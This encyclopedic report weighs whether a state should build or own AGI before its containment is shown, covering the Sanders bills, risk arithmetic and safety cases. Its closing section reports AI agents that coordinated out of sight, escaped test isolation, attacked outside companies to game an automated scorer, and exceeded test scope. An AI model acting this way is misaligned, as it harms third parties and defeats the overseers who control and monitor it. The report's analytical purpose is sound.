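# Whether the state should build AGI before its containment has been demonstrated

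## What it means for the state to own or build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build AGI, and in 2026 American politicians began to argue over what the government should do about it. Some proposed that the public own part or all of those companies, while others proposed outlawing the most capable systems. The dispute is partly about containment, which means keeping an AI system within limits its operators have set. If nobody has shown that AGI will stay within such limits, it is an open question whether a state should build it, own it or leave it alone.

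Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has put forward both kinds of proposal. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to give the public half of every large AI company. In September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI work until a new federal department had written safety rules, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The two bills seem to conflict, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would gain from whatever the company built next, and most of all from the superintelligence that the second bill would ban.

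Sanders evidently sees no conflict between public ownership and the ban. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, his New York Times essay previewing the ownership bill, he already wrote of "a very real fear" that AI smarter than people could come to function independently. By December he was urging the Senate to pass the pause and the ban, and Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* still listed public ownership of AI among Sanders's major concerns. The two bills are compatible because the ownership bill determines who holds the shares, collects the money and votes, while the ban determines what nobody may make. A state could pass both, much as it could own a chemical company and outlaw nerve gas.

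### Half of every large AI company

The ownership bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18 with Sanders as its only sponsor, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It would impose a one-time 50% tax that companies pay in stock. The text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* requires a company to issue new shares until the Treasury holds exactly half of every class. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 more for the Treasury rather than hand over 50 existing ones. This would bring the total to 200 and halve existing shareholders' percentage stakes. If the company later issues more stock, for example to employees, it owes the Treasury a matching amount.

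The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or "AI services", which covers models whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies affected. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and Axios doubted that anyone could decide which parts of a large, integrated technology firm count as AI.

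The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It proposed paying out 5% of the fund each year, which comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. The plan's weak point is raising that cash, because the fund could not sell its shares and would depend on company dividends. Sanders conceded to reporters that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Even Wilkins and Tucker (2026), who defend the plan in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, expect only tens of billions of dollars a year at current valuations.

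Sanders cares more about the votes, and in NPR's interview *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* he called public representation inside the companies "the more important point". A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the votes and name directors to each company's board. The president would choose the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders draw up, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The directors they name could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Containment is not among these priorities, so a commissioner worried about it would have to argue from public safety. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one of the seven seats would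 go to a member with "AI safety expertise", but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI.

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could defeat any motion that needs a majority but could not carry one on its own. It could only vote down what comes to a vote, and a company's managers may start a training run without asking shareholders or the board. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. American Action Forum finds it unclear how anyone would enforce that clause, since all the public directors would share one mandate. If courts did enforce it, the commission might be unable to make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slow down together, which is the most obvious safety use of the scheme.

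### From a few shares to a state project

State ownership covers several arrangements, which differ most in how much say the government has over what a laboratory builds.

Shares alone give the state very little control. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly floating the idea that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that President Trump, asked in late September whether he would nationalise the leading labs, said no, but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares, as the government did with 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Some advocates want to limit the state's influence as a shareholder. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector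 AI Coming to an End* argues for capping or suspending the state's votes so that no government can dictate what a model may output.

The Sanders bill is the current proposal for giving the state board seats. Wilkins and Tucker, both of the Roosevelt Institute, argue that seats let officials shape corporate decisions from the inside and faster than regulation does. They cite US Steel, where the Trump administration made the company reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois, within months of gaining partial control. Altman told Sanders that the public should have equity but that he could not support 50%, as Munis (2026) reported in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*.

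A government can also run its own AI model. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders have argued for this since *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023). *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (June 2026) presents their idea as an alternative to the senator's fund. Public institutions would build and operate AI models that private firms must match or beat to win customers, as a public health insurer might put pressure on private ones. Schneier and Nathan Sanders give the example of Apertus, a language model that researchers at Swiss universities built on public supercomputers. They admit that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. A state that followed the Swiss example would be building AI but not AGI. It would have to decide whether to build AGI only if private labs built it first and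 the public model had to keep up.

In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing full public ownership if the companies fail as investments. Congress would oversee their research arms as national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. The public labs would aim to build useful tools, and Schneier and Sanders dismiss the goal of replacing people with AGI as "fanciful and anti-social". The state would therefore own the leading AGI companies but decline to build AGI. This restraint rests largely on doubt that AGI is a realistic goal, so the state might abandon it if evidence showed otherwise.

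The far end of the range is a project that the state itself directs, like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Bostrom (2025) noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no national government was publicly known to run a frontier AGI effort as of 2025.

### Why a rule against building need not forbid owning

The state builds AGI if it develops the system itself or commissions and directs the work. Building and owning can each occur without the other. Under the Sanders bill, the Treasury would hold half of Nvidia's AI business without any public employee training a model. A government could also commission an AGI system and direct every step while the contractor kept legal title.

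A government can stop AGI development without owning shares in the company doing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep AGI companies in private hands, with shareholders all over the world and a government promise not to nationalise them. The host government could still shut down work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. He treats ownership and control as one half of AGI governance and government regulation as the other.

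Someone can think the state should not build AGI without thinking it should not hold stock in AI companies. That second conclusion needs a further premise, and the most plausible one concerns incentives. Nathan Sanders and Schneier warn that a government with a large stake will want the stake to grow, and will remove regulations and promote sales to that end. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute makes a related complaint, which Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. He says that a government that investigates, taxes and buys from AI companies cannot stay neutral while it owns part of them.

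Both camps cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund is the largest in the world. Nathan Sanders and Schneier write that the fund's oil holdings have not made the oil companies greener and have made the Norwegian government slower to act on climate. Wilkins and Tucker reply, in effect, that the same government has told the fund to push more than 7,000 companies towards net-zero emissions by 2050. That instruction is weaker evidence than a change in the companies' behaviour would be, and neither essay measures what the companies did. The size of the stake probably matters more than the Norwegian precedent. A state with a 5% stake has public money at risk in AGI but almost no power over the research, which may be less safe than holding half with a veto, or holding nothing.

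### Four ways to treat a hazardous technology

A state that considers a technology dangerous can license private makers, own the technology alongside them, keep it as a state monopoly, or renounce it, which means banning it for everyone, including itself.

| Treatment | May private firms build it? | May the state build it? | Nearest proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Yes, with approval | It regulates and does not build | Federal approval for advanced AI, in the Sanders–Casar bill |
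| Ownership alongside private makers | Yes | It holds shares, or competes | The Sanders ownership bill; the AI Public Option |
| State monopoly | No | Yes | A Manhattan-style project that also closed private labs |
| Renunciation | No | No | The ban on superintelligence |

The word "ban" could describe either of the last two rows. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the bill's maximum of 20 years in prison to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the United States punishes private citizens who make nuclear weapons while keeping its own arsenal, which is a monopoly. The September announcement, by contrast, covers every "person or entity". Nationalisation is not necessarily a monopoly, since Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect that some private labs might remain.

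The exclusion argument, which this report examines, is that the state should neither build nor own AGI until someone has demonstrated its containment. By itself, the argument rules out both a state monopoly and state ownership alongside private makers. It is compatible with both licensing and renunciation because it restricts the state and leaves open what private companies may do. A state that accepted the argument and did nothing more would leave AGI to OpenAI and its rivals.

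### What the terms cover

The line between AGI and superintelligence is unsettled and can depend on a single verb. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, counts systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks as superintelligence. A system that only matches people is usually called AGI, so a law with that wording would ban AGI too. Cappelletti's account of the bill, from three weeks later, uses only "exceeds". Bostrom sets the threshold by effects rather than by comparison with people. He means AGI capable enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed.

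Containment applies to a system, its copies and its effects. It differs from alignment, the attempt to give a system acceptable aims, because it has to hold whatever the system is inclined to do. A hostile program on a sealed computer is contained but misaligned, while a benevolent one that copies itself across the internet against instructions is uncontained but aligned, at least if one judges it by its aims. Containment failed in a case involving OpenAI agents, regardless of what the agents were trying to do. According to the senator's office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 of them had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice.

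Containment has been demonstrated only if someone other than the builder has judged the evidence sufficient, for a system of a stated capability and with a stated probability of failure. It is not enough that nothing has escaped so far.

The main reply to the exclusion argument is that containment is an engineering problem, with the same answer whether a ministry or a company runs the laboratory. Its defenders could call this the independence objection or, since "orthogonal" is a common word for "independent", the orthogonality objection, but the second name is easily confused with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an older and unrelated idea. Bostrom's thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. This means we shouldn't expect a system to have good aims just because it is intelligent, which is a reason to want containment.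 The thesis has no bearing on who should own the laboratory, so a reader can accept it and still reject the objection.

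## The argument that the state should not build AGI it cannot show to be contained

The exclusion argument runs in four steps:

1. If AGI escaped its operators' control, the loss could be irreversible and would fall on everyone.
2. Whoever creates a risk of that kind must show beforehand that it is acceptably small.
3. Nobody has shown this for AGI, because nobody has demonstrated containment.
4. So the state should not build AGI until someone has.

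No single author appears to have published the whole argument. Opponents of AGI have argued that losing control could be irreversible, that builders carry the burden of proof, and that nobody has met it, but they usually had companies in mind. Applying these claims to the state is a reconstruction, as is the longer version of the argument, which holds that the state must not own AGI either.

The claim of irreversible loss is better supported for superintelligence than for AGI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that superintelligence would end human control of the future, including every government's control of its own country. He is less certain about AGI. He grants that a system about as capable as a human expert might be manageable, as clever people are, but he mainly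 fears that it would improve itself until nobody could manage it. He thinks people could still prevent that, "especially if AGI is relatively centralized" and its owners feel no pressure to race. An advocate of a single state project could quote that passage.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, makes a similar argument. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, and they would stop short of AGI largely because AGI that could do AI research might soon produce superintelligence. The argument that building AGI would be irreversible therefore also assumes that superintelligence would follow before anyone could intervene. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants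 in a 2025 roundtable at the US Capitol made a weaker claim that does not need this assumption, warning that failures of autonomous systems could be "difficult to detect, interrupt, or reverse".

Makers of drugs and aircraft already have to show that their products are safe. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the Future of Life Institute's president, would treat AGI like a drug that regulators have not yet approved. In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from October 2024, he asks for quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear reactors, whose designers must show a meltdown risk below 0.0001% a year. Drug regulators mostly restrict sales and human trials, so the drug analogy alone would let a state build AGI and keep it in the laboratory. Tegmark addresses this by also comparing AGI to bioengineering that could start a pandemic, where safety standards apply to development too.

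Aguirre and Tegmark both hold that nobody knows how to control AGI. Alignment, rather than containment, might make the risk small. Scher and colleagues would lift their halt once researchers had solved alignment, and a system with reliably good aims might be safe without being contained. The best reason to insist on containment is that nobody can yet inspect a system and establish what its aims are. If someone found a way to do that, a reader could accept the rest of the argument and still accept the state building AGI without showing that it is contained.

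### How small the risk would have to be

Suppose that building AGI brings a benefit B, and that there is a probability p of losing control of it, which would bring a loss L. Building is worthwhile only if B is larger than the expected loss, p × L, so p must be below B/L. This assumes that the benefit arrives even if control fails. If failure would destroy the benefit too, p must be below B/(B + L), which is almost the same limit when L is much larger than B.

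In an invented case, AGI is worth $10 trillion to a country and losing control of it would cost $1,000 trillion, so the limit B/L is 1%. If p is 0.5%, the expected loss is $5 trillion and the project has an expected net gain of $5 trillion. If p is 2%, the expected loss is $20 trillion and the country would do better not to build.

Irreversibility makes L larger, because the loss includes everything people would have had in later years. If L were ten times as large, the limit would fall to 0.1%. Irreversibility also gives the state a reason to wait, since it can still build later but cannot undo a loss of control. The simple rule leaves this out because it compares building now with never building. Suppose a ten-year delay costs $4 trillion of the $10 trillion benefit, and research during those years cuts p from 0.5% to 0.05%. Building now is worth $10 trillion minus an expected loss of $5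 trillion, or $5 trillion. Waiting is worth $6 trillion minus an expected loss of $0.5 trillion, or $5.5 trillion. Waiting is therefore better here even though the original risk was below the limit. If the research had achieved nothing, waiting would have been worth only $1 trillion, so the case for delay depends on how much the research reduces p.

Uncertainty about p also favours caution, at least when the range is wide. Suppose the state knows only that p lies between 0.1% and 10%, and spreads its belief evenly over a logarithmic scale. There is then an even chance that p is below the 1% limit, but its average value is about 2.15%, because the high values raise the average. The expected loss is therefore $21.5 trillion, more than twice the benefit.

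Published estimates of the risk are far higher than 1%. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. They call even 10% unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. These numbers are personal judgements about AI in general, not derived from the failure rate of any particular containment system. That weakens them as evidence, but it also helps the exclusion argument, because if the builder bears the burden of proof, one who cannot narrow the range has not justified being allowed to build.

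### Why the state in particular

So far the argument applies as much to a company as to a government. The reasons for singling out the state are mostly reconstructed, and critics reply that none of them is unique to the state.

One reason is that taxpayers cannot refuse to fund a state laboratory, whereas someone who distrusts OpenAI can refuse to buy its products or shares. This is a point about complicity more than safety, because neither kind of refusal would protect anyone from an AI system that had escaped. Such a system would also endanger foreigners, who have no vote on the project.

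The state also owes its citizens protection, and it arguably breaks that duty if it gambles with their lives. Aguirre writes that AI companies are taking part in "the potential overthrow of world governments", whether or not they intend to. A government that built uncontainable AGI would be risking its own overthrow. But officials who expect a hostile power to build AGI first may think the same duty requires them to build it before that power does.

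The strongest reason seems to be that a government building AGI can use its public authority to classify the project's results, exempt it from ordinary law and approve its safety evidence. Demonstrating containment requires a judge other than the builder, and a regulator that answers to the same president as the laboratory is hardly independent. A private laboratory can at least be overseen by a regulator that did not commission its work.

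Aguirre also worries about war. He thinks no existing institution could house AGI development "without inviting immediate attack", because rivals would conclude that the system was either out of control, and so a threat to everyone, or under control, and so a threat to them. He says the same of companies, but a rival would presumably find it harder to dismiss a government project as ordinary business. He allows that countries might one day create a suitable international institution. The panellists at the Capitol roundtable were also sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, and several thought the US government lacked the capacity to prepare for advanced AI. A government could in principle build that capacity, so its absence is a better reason for the state to delay building AGI than for a lasting ban on it doing so.

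### What the advocates have asked for

The best-known demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably". The institute has counted 71,390 signatures. The statement names no builder, so the prohibition would cover a government laboratory as well as OpenAI. But it applies only to superintelligence, so a state that built AGI and stopped there would comply. Scientific consensus is also a different test from demonstrated containment, because scientists might remain divided despite good evidence about a particular system.

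The signatories disagree about whether they signed a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The two readings have the same effect as long as nobody has met the conditions. They differ once a builder offers evidence of control, because under Russell's reading someone has to consider that evidence.

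Sanders and Casar, by contrast, would ban superintelligence permanently. The exclusion argument does not support this, because it gives no reason to keep AGI from the state after containment has been successfully demonstrated. A permanent ban would need the further claim that containment is impossible, or that superintelligence would be bad even if contained. Aguirre is close to holding that containment is impossible. He compares a person controlling superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, and says the impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact". Even so, he allows that humanity might later choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

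Aguirre's proposal is closer to the exclusion argument than the Statement is, because it covers AGI. He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants "extensive safety and controllability guarantees before development and deployment" for the most dangerous systems. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he explains that a guarantee is the probability of some event together with a reason to believe that figure. Containment would not fully satisfy him, because a perfectly obedient AGI would still concentrate power in whichever company or government controlled it.

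Scher and colleagues propose an international halt that would bind governments directly. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members forbid new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Members would also restrict research that could get around the limit, and the United States and China could each check that the other had no secret project. The limit is a tenth of the threshold in Sanders's ownership bill, so the halt would outlaw every new model large enough to fall under that bill. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI, imposes costs on industry and opens some paths to authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider racing to superintelligence more dangerous.

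All of these people want to restrict development, which they can do without forbidding public ownership. Aguirre even favours it. He recommends government-developed AI under democratic oversight, and suggests that a sovereign wealth fund could hold large stakes in AI companies and pay dividends to the public, much as Sanders proposed 15 months later. But in making these suggestions, he assumes that AGI and superintelligence would already be off limits. In place of a Manhattan Project for AGI, he wants an "Apollo project for controllable, secure, trustworthy systems", which would include work on proving that an AI system has an off switch.

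Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official who signed the Statement, comes closest to putting a condition on owners. In Hardin's press release, he says AGI "must not be unleashed" until "developers and their funders" know that it cannot escape human control. A state that bought shares to finance an AI company would be a funder, but the Treasury probably would not be one under the Sanders bill, because it would pay nothing for its shares.

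### What the public supports

Most American voters accept the principle behind the exclusion argument, but far fewer choose a ban when a poll offers them something milder. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The same poll asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI until research proved it safe. They chose the standards by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. These questions are not strictly comparable with the one about control, because the ban covered weaker systems.

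Polls from September show the same pattern. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported broad support for the pause and the ban. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four options, found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% only wanted them to slow down.

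The best evidence on AGI itself comes from *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults. For "expert-level" AI, 40% wanted no development until it was proven safe and controllable, and another 17% wanted none ever, a total of 57%. The total for superhuman AI was 64%. Respondents ranked national government agencies a close second to international scientific organisations among the bodies that should decide the direction of advanced AI. People who trust an agency to direct AI might well let one build it. The polls therefore give much stronger support to requiring proof of safety before AGI is developed than to barring the state from building it.

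### The cost of waiting

A state that declines to build AGI also takes a risk. If AGI would have cured a disease, some people will die of that disease because the state waited. Aguirre calls slower medical progress "a real cost", and precaution on behalf of those patients would be a reason to build.

Nick Bostrom takes this objection furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone now alive will otherwise die. Suppose a person has 40 years left but could expect 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Success would add 1,360 years and failure would cost 40. Because failure would also destroy the benefit, the break-even risk is B/(B + L), where B is the benefit and L the loss. Here that is 1,360/1,400, so the gamble lengthens this person's life on average at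 any risk below about 97%. Moving quickly is still often the better choice in Bostrom's fuller models, which account for quality of life, progress in safety and the lower value people may put on distant years.

The result depends on counting only people alive today. Bostrom warns in a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left out the aim of minimising existential risk for its own sake, and he does not endorse the narrower standpoint all things considered. If future generations count, L is vastly larger and the acceptable risk is smaller. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

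Bostrom's standpoint may suit a state better than a moral philosopher, because governments answer to the living. From that standpoint, the state's duty to protect its citizens gives the exclusion argument little support, since nearly all of them will die without some medical revolution. A better reply to Bostrom is that citizens cannot opt out. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and a 20-year-old might refuse an operation that an 80-year-old would gladly risk. A government that built superintelligence would impose its risks on both of them, and on the rest of the world, whether or not they consented.

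Even people who weigh the interests of all humanity might accept some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who valued their own survival would accept even more. An official who hopes to live to see the benefits may therefore approve a risk that is too high for everyone else, which is another reason to have an outsider judge the evidence.

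Aguirre answers the objection by arguing that waiting has an "enormous asymmetric benefit". If AGI can eventually be safe, "almost everyone" will still enjoy it later, whereas a failed attempt could end everything. But "almost" leaves out the people who die in the meantime, roughly 60 million a year, and for them the delay is as irreversible as a catastrophe. The asymmetry holds for humanity or a country, which outlasts its members, but not for each person in it.

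Delay also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so postponing it lowers total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the others. Treating extinction as an infinite loss does not help, for the same reason. The rule would then forbid any project with the slightest chance of causing extinction, but doing nothing also carries some chance of extinction. The state would have to compare the total risk with AGI to the total risk without it.

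Aguirre and Tegmark's second reply is that people can get most of the benefits without AGI. Aguirre uses "Tool AI" to mean systems that do not combine high autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence, such as those that predict the structure of proteins or drive cars. If such tools delivered $8 trillion of the $10 trillion in the earlier example, B would be the remaining $2 trillion and the acceptable risk would fall from 1% to 0.2%. Tegmark concludes that AGI would be "worth the wait" even if it took another couple of decades. But neither he nor Aguirre measures how much the tools would deliver, and Aguirre's answer on whether people can manage them is "a clear...maybe". The reply is weakest on the benefit that matters most to Bostrom, since Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer with tools alone.

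The exclusion argument requires a builder to show only that the risk is acceptably small, as makers of jet engines do. This partly addresses the worry that a strict burden of proof would forbid nearly everything, since nobody could have shown in advance that the steam engine or the internet would do no serious harm. The argument also applies only to harms that are irreversible and fall on everyone, so it does not cover the steam engine and probably covers little besides AGI and research that could start a pandemic.

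But engineers learn how often jet engines fail by running them, and nobody can run an AGI system that the law forbids anyone to build. If building AGI were the only way to demonstrate its containment, a ban on building it until then would be permanent. Defenders of the exclusion argument therefore have to name evidence that a builder could produce beforehand. Aguirre's main hope is mathematical proof, for example a proof that a human can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such properties for short programs, and he expects AI to extend the method to much longer ones, perhaps including AI systems.

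## What would count as demonstrating containment

People can check a claim that an AGI system is contained only if it specifies the system it covers, the limits that must hold, the tolerated chance of failure, the evidence, and who judges that evidence. For example, a builder might claim that a particular model, using particular tools on a particular network, has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of copying itself to any machine outside that network, and that a regulator has examined the evidence and agrees.

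The system includes the model's tools as well as the model, because a model with a web browser is harder to contain than the same model without one. The builder also has to state how capable the system is, since a barrier that contains one model may not contain a more capable one. Biologists match a laboratory's precautions to the pathogen for a similar reason. The limits have to cover what the model does as well as where it can be copied, because a model kept on its own computers could still break into other companies' systems from there, as several models did in 2026.

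If nobody may build AGI until someone has tested it, nobody can ever build it. Stating the level of capability that a demonstration covers partly solves this problem. A builder could demonstrate containment, with a safety margin, for a system well short of AGI, and then ask permission to build a slightly stronger one. This works only if each step is small compared with the margin and somebody can measure both. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. By November, METR described a later version, Mythos 5.2, as "a substantial step" above another recent Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers. A builder taking steps of that size would need a very wide margin.

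### How a safety case joins the parts

Engineers combine the five parts in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying it to advanced AI. Engineers start writing the safety case when they start the design and revise it until they decommission the system. They break the overall claim into smaller claims and support each with evidence or further claims, so a reviewer who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails.

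Anthropic has published arguments of this kind about its own models since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of a model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument into eight claims. Some are about the models' aims, for example that severe but unnoticed misalignment present in every situation is "very unlikely". One is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Others are about safeguards, such as monitoring and sandboxing (running a model inside a restricted computing environment). Anthropic also claims that it has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

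A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if the safeguards also fail to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model is hostile and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail against a hostile model. The overall risk is then 0.3%. But containment has to hold whatever the model is inclined to do, so a containment case must assume that the model is hostile and rely on the safeguards alone. The builder therefore has to reduce the 30% chance that the safeguards fail.

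By that standard, Anthropic's August argument is weakest where containment matters most, which is when a model is secretly misaligned all the time. The company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe in that case, compared with "likely" for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts. Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on the models' aims being roughly what Anthropic believes they are. That may be good enough for today's models, but it is mainly a case for alignment, with containment as a backup. A demonstration of containment would also need a number where the argument uses words like "likely".

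METR has reviewed these reports as an outsider and has sometimes disagreed with them. In May 2026 it decided that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's access has varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither. METR's disagreement is useful to the public, but METR is only an adviser and cannot stop a release.

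### Models that reached outside systems in 2026

Mythos 5, one of the models the August report covers, had already broken into real organisations' systems during a test. OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed similar cases in 2026.

The largest incident was OpenAI's. In July, its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had tried to isolate each agent (a copy of a model working on a task) from the internet and from the other agents. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers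 and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

Containment is partly institutional. OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents, but a warning existed for two months before anyone with the authority to act understood it. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or see its importance. They repaired the service and let the tests resume, and by July 8 the agents were communicating again and back on the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether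 its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on July 20.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Escape was apparently not a goal in itself. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. So a system may break containment without any hostile goal, just because it keeps looking for ways to finish a task it cannot do. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more monitoring.

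Anthropic's cases began with a simpler failure. Anthropic found four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which a configuration error left a test environment built by an outside partner connected to the internet. The models had been told they were offline. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found nothing worse. One of the four incidents happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August.

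Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that Mythos 5 had dismissed clear evidence that it was on the real internet and had behaved recklessly. Both explanations can be true, since the environment failed to contain the models and the models then behaved badly. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to staff and transcripts.

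Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a different kind of incident when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the runs are better evidence about the model's alignment than about containment. They do suggest that instructions alone are a poor way to contain a model.

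ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions that Meta admitted to a similar problem, and CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

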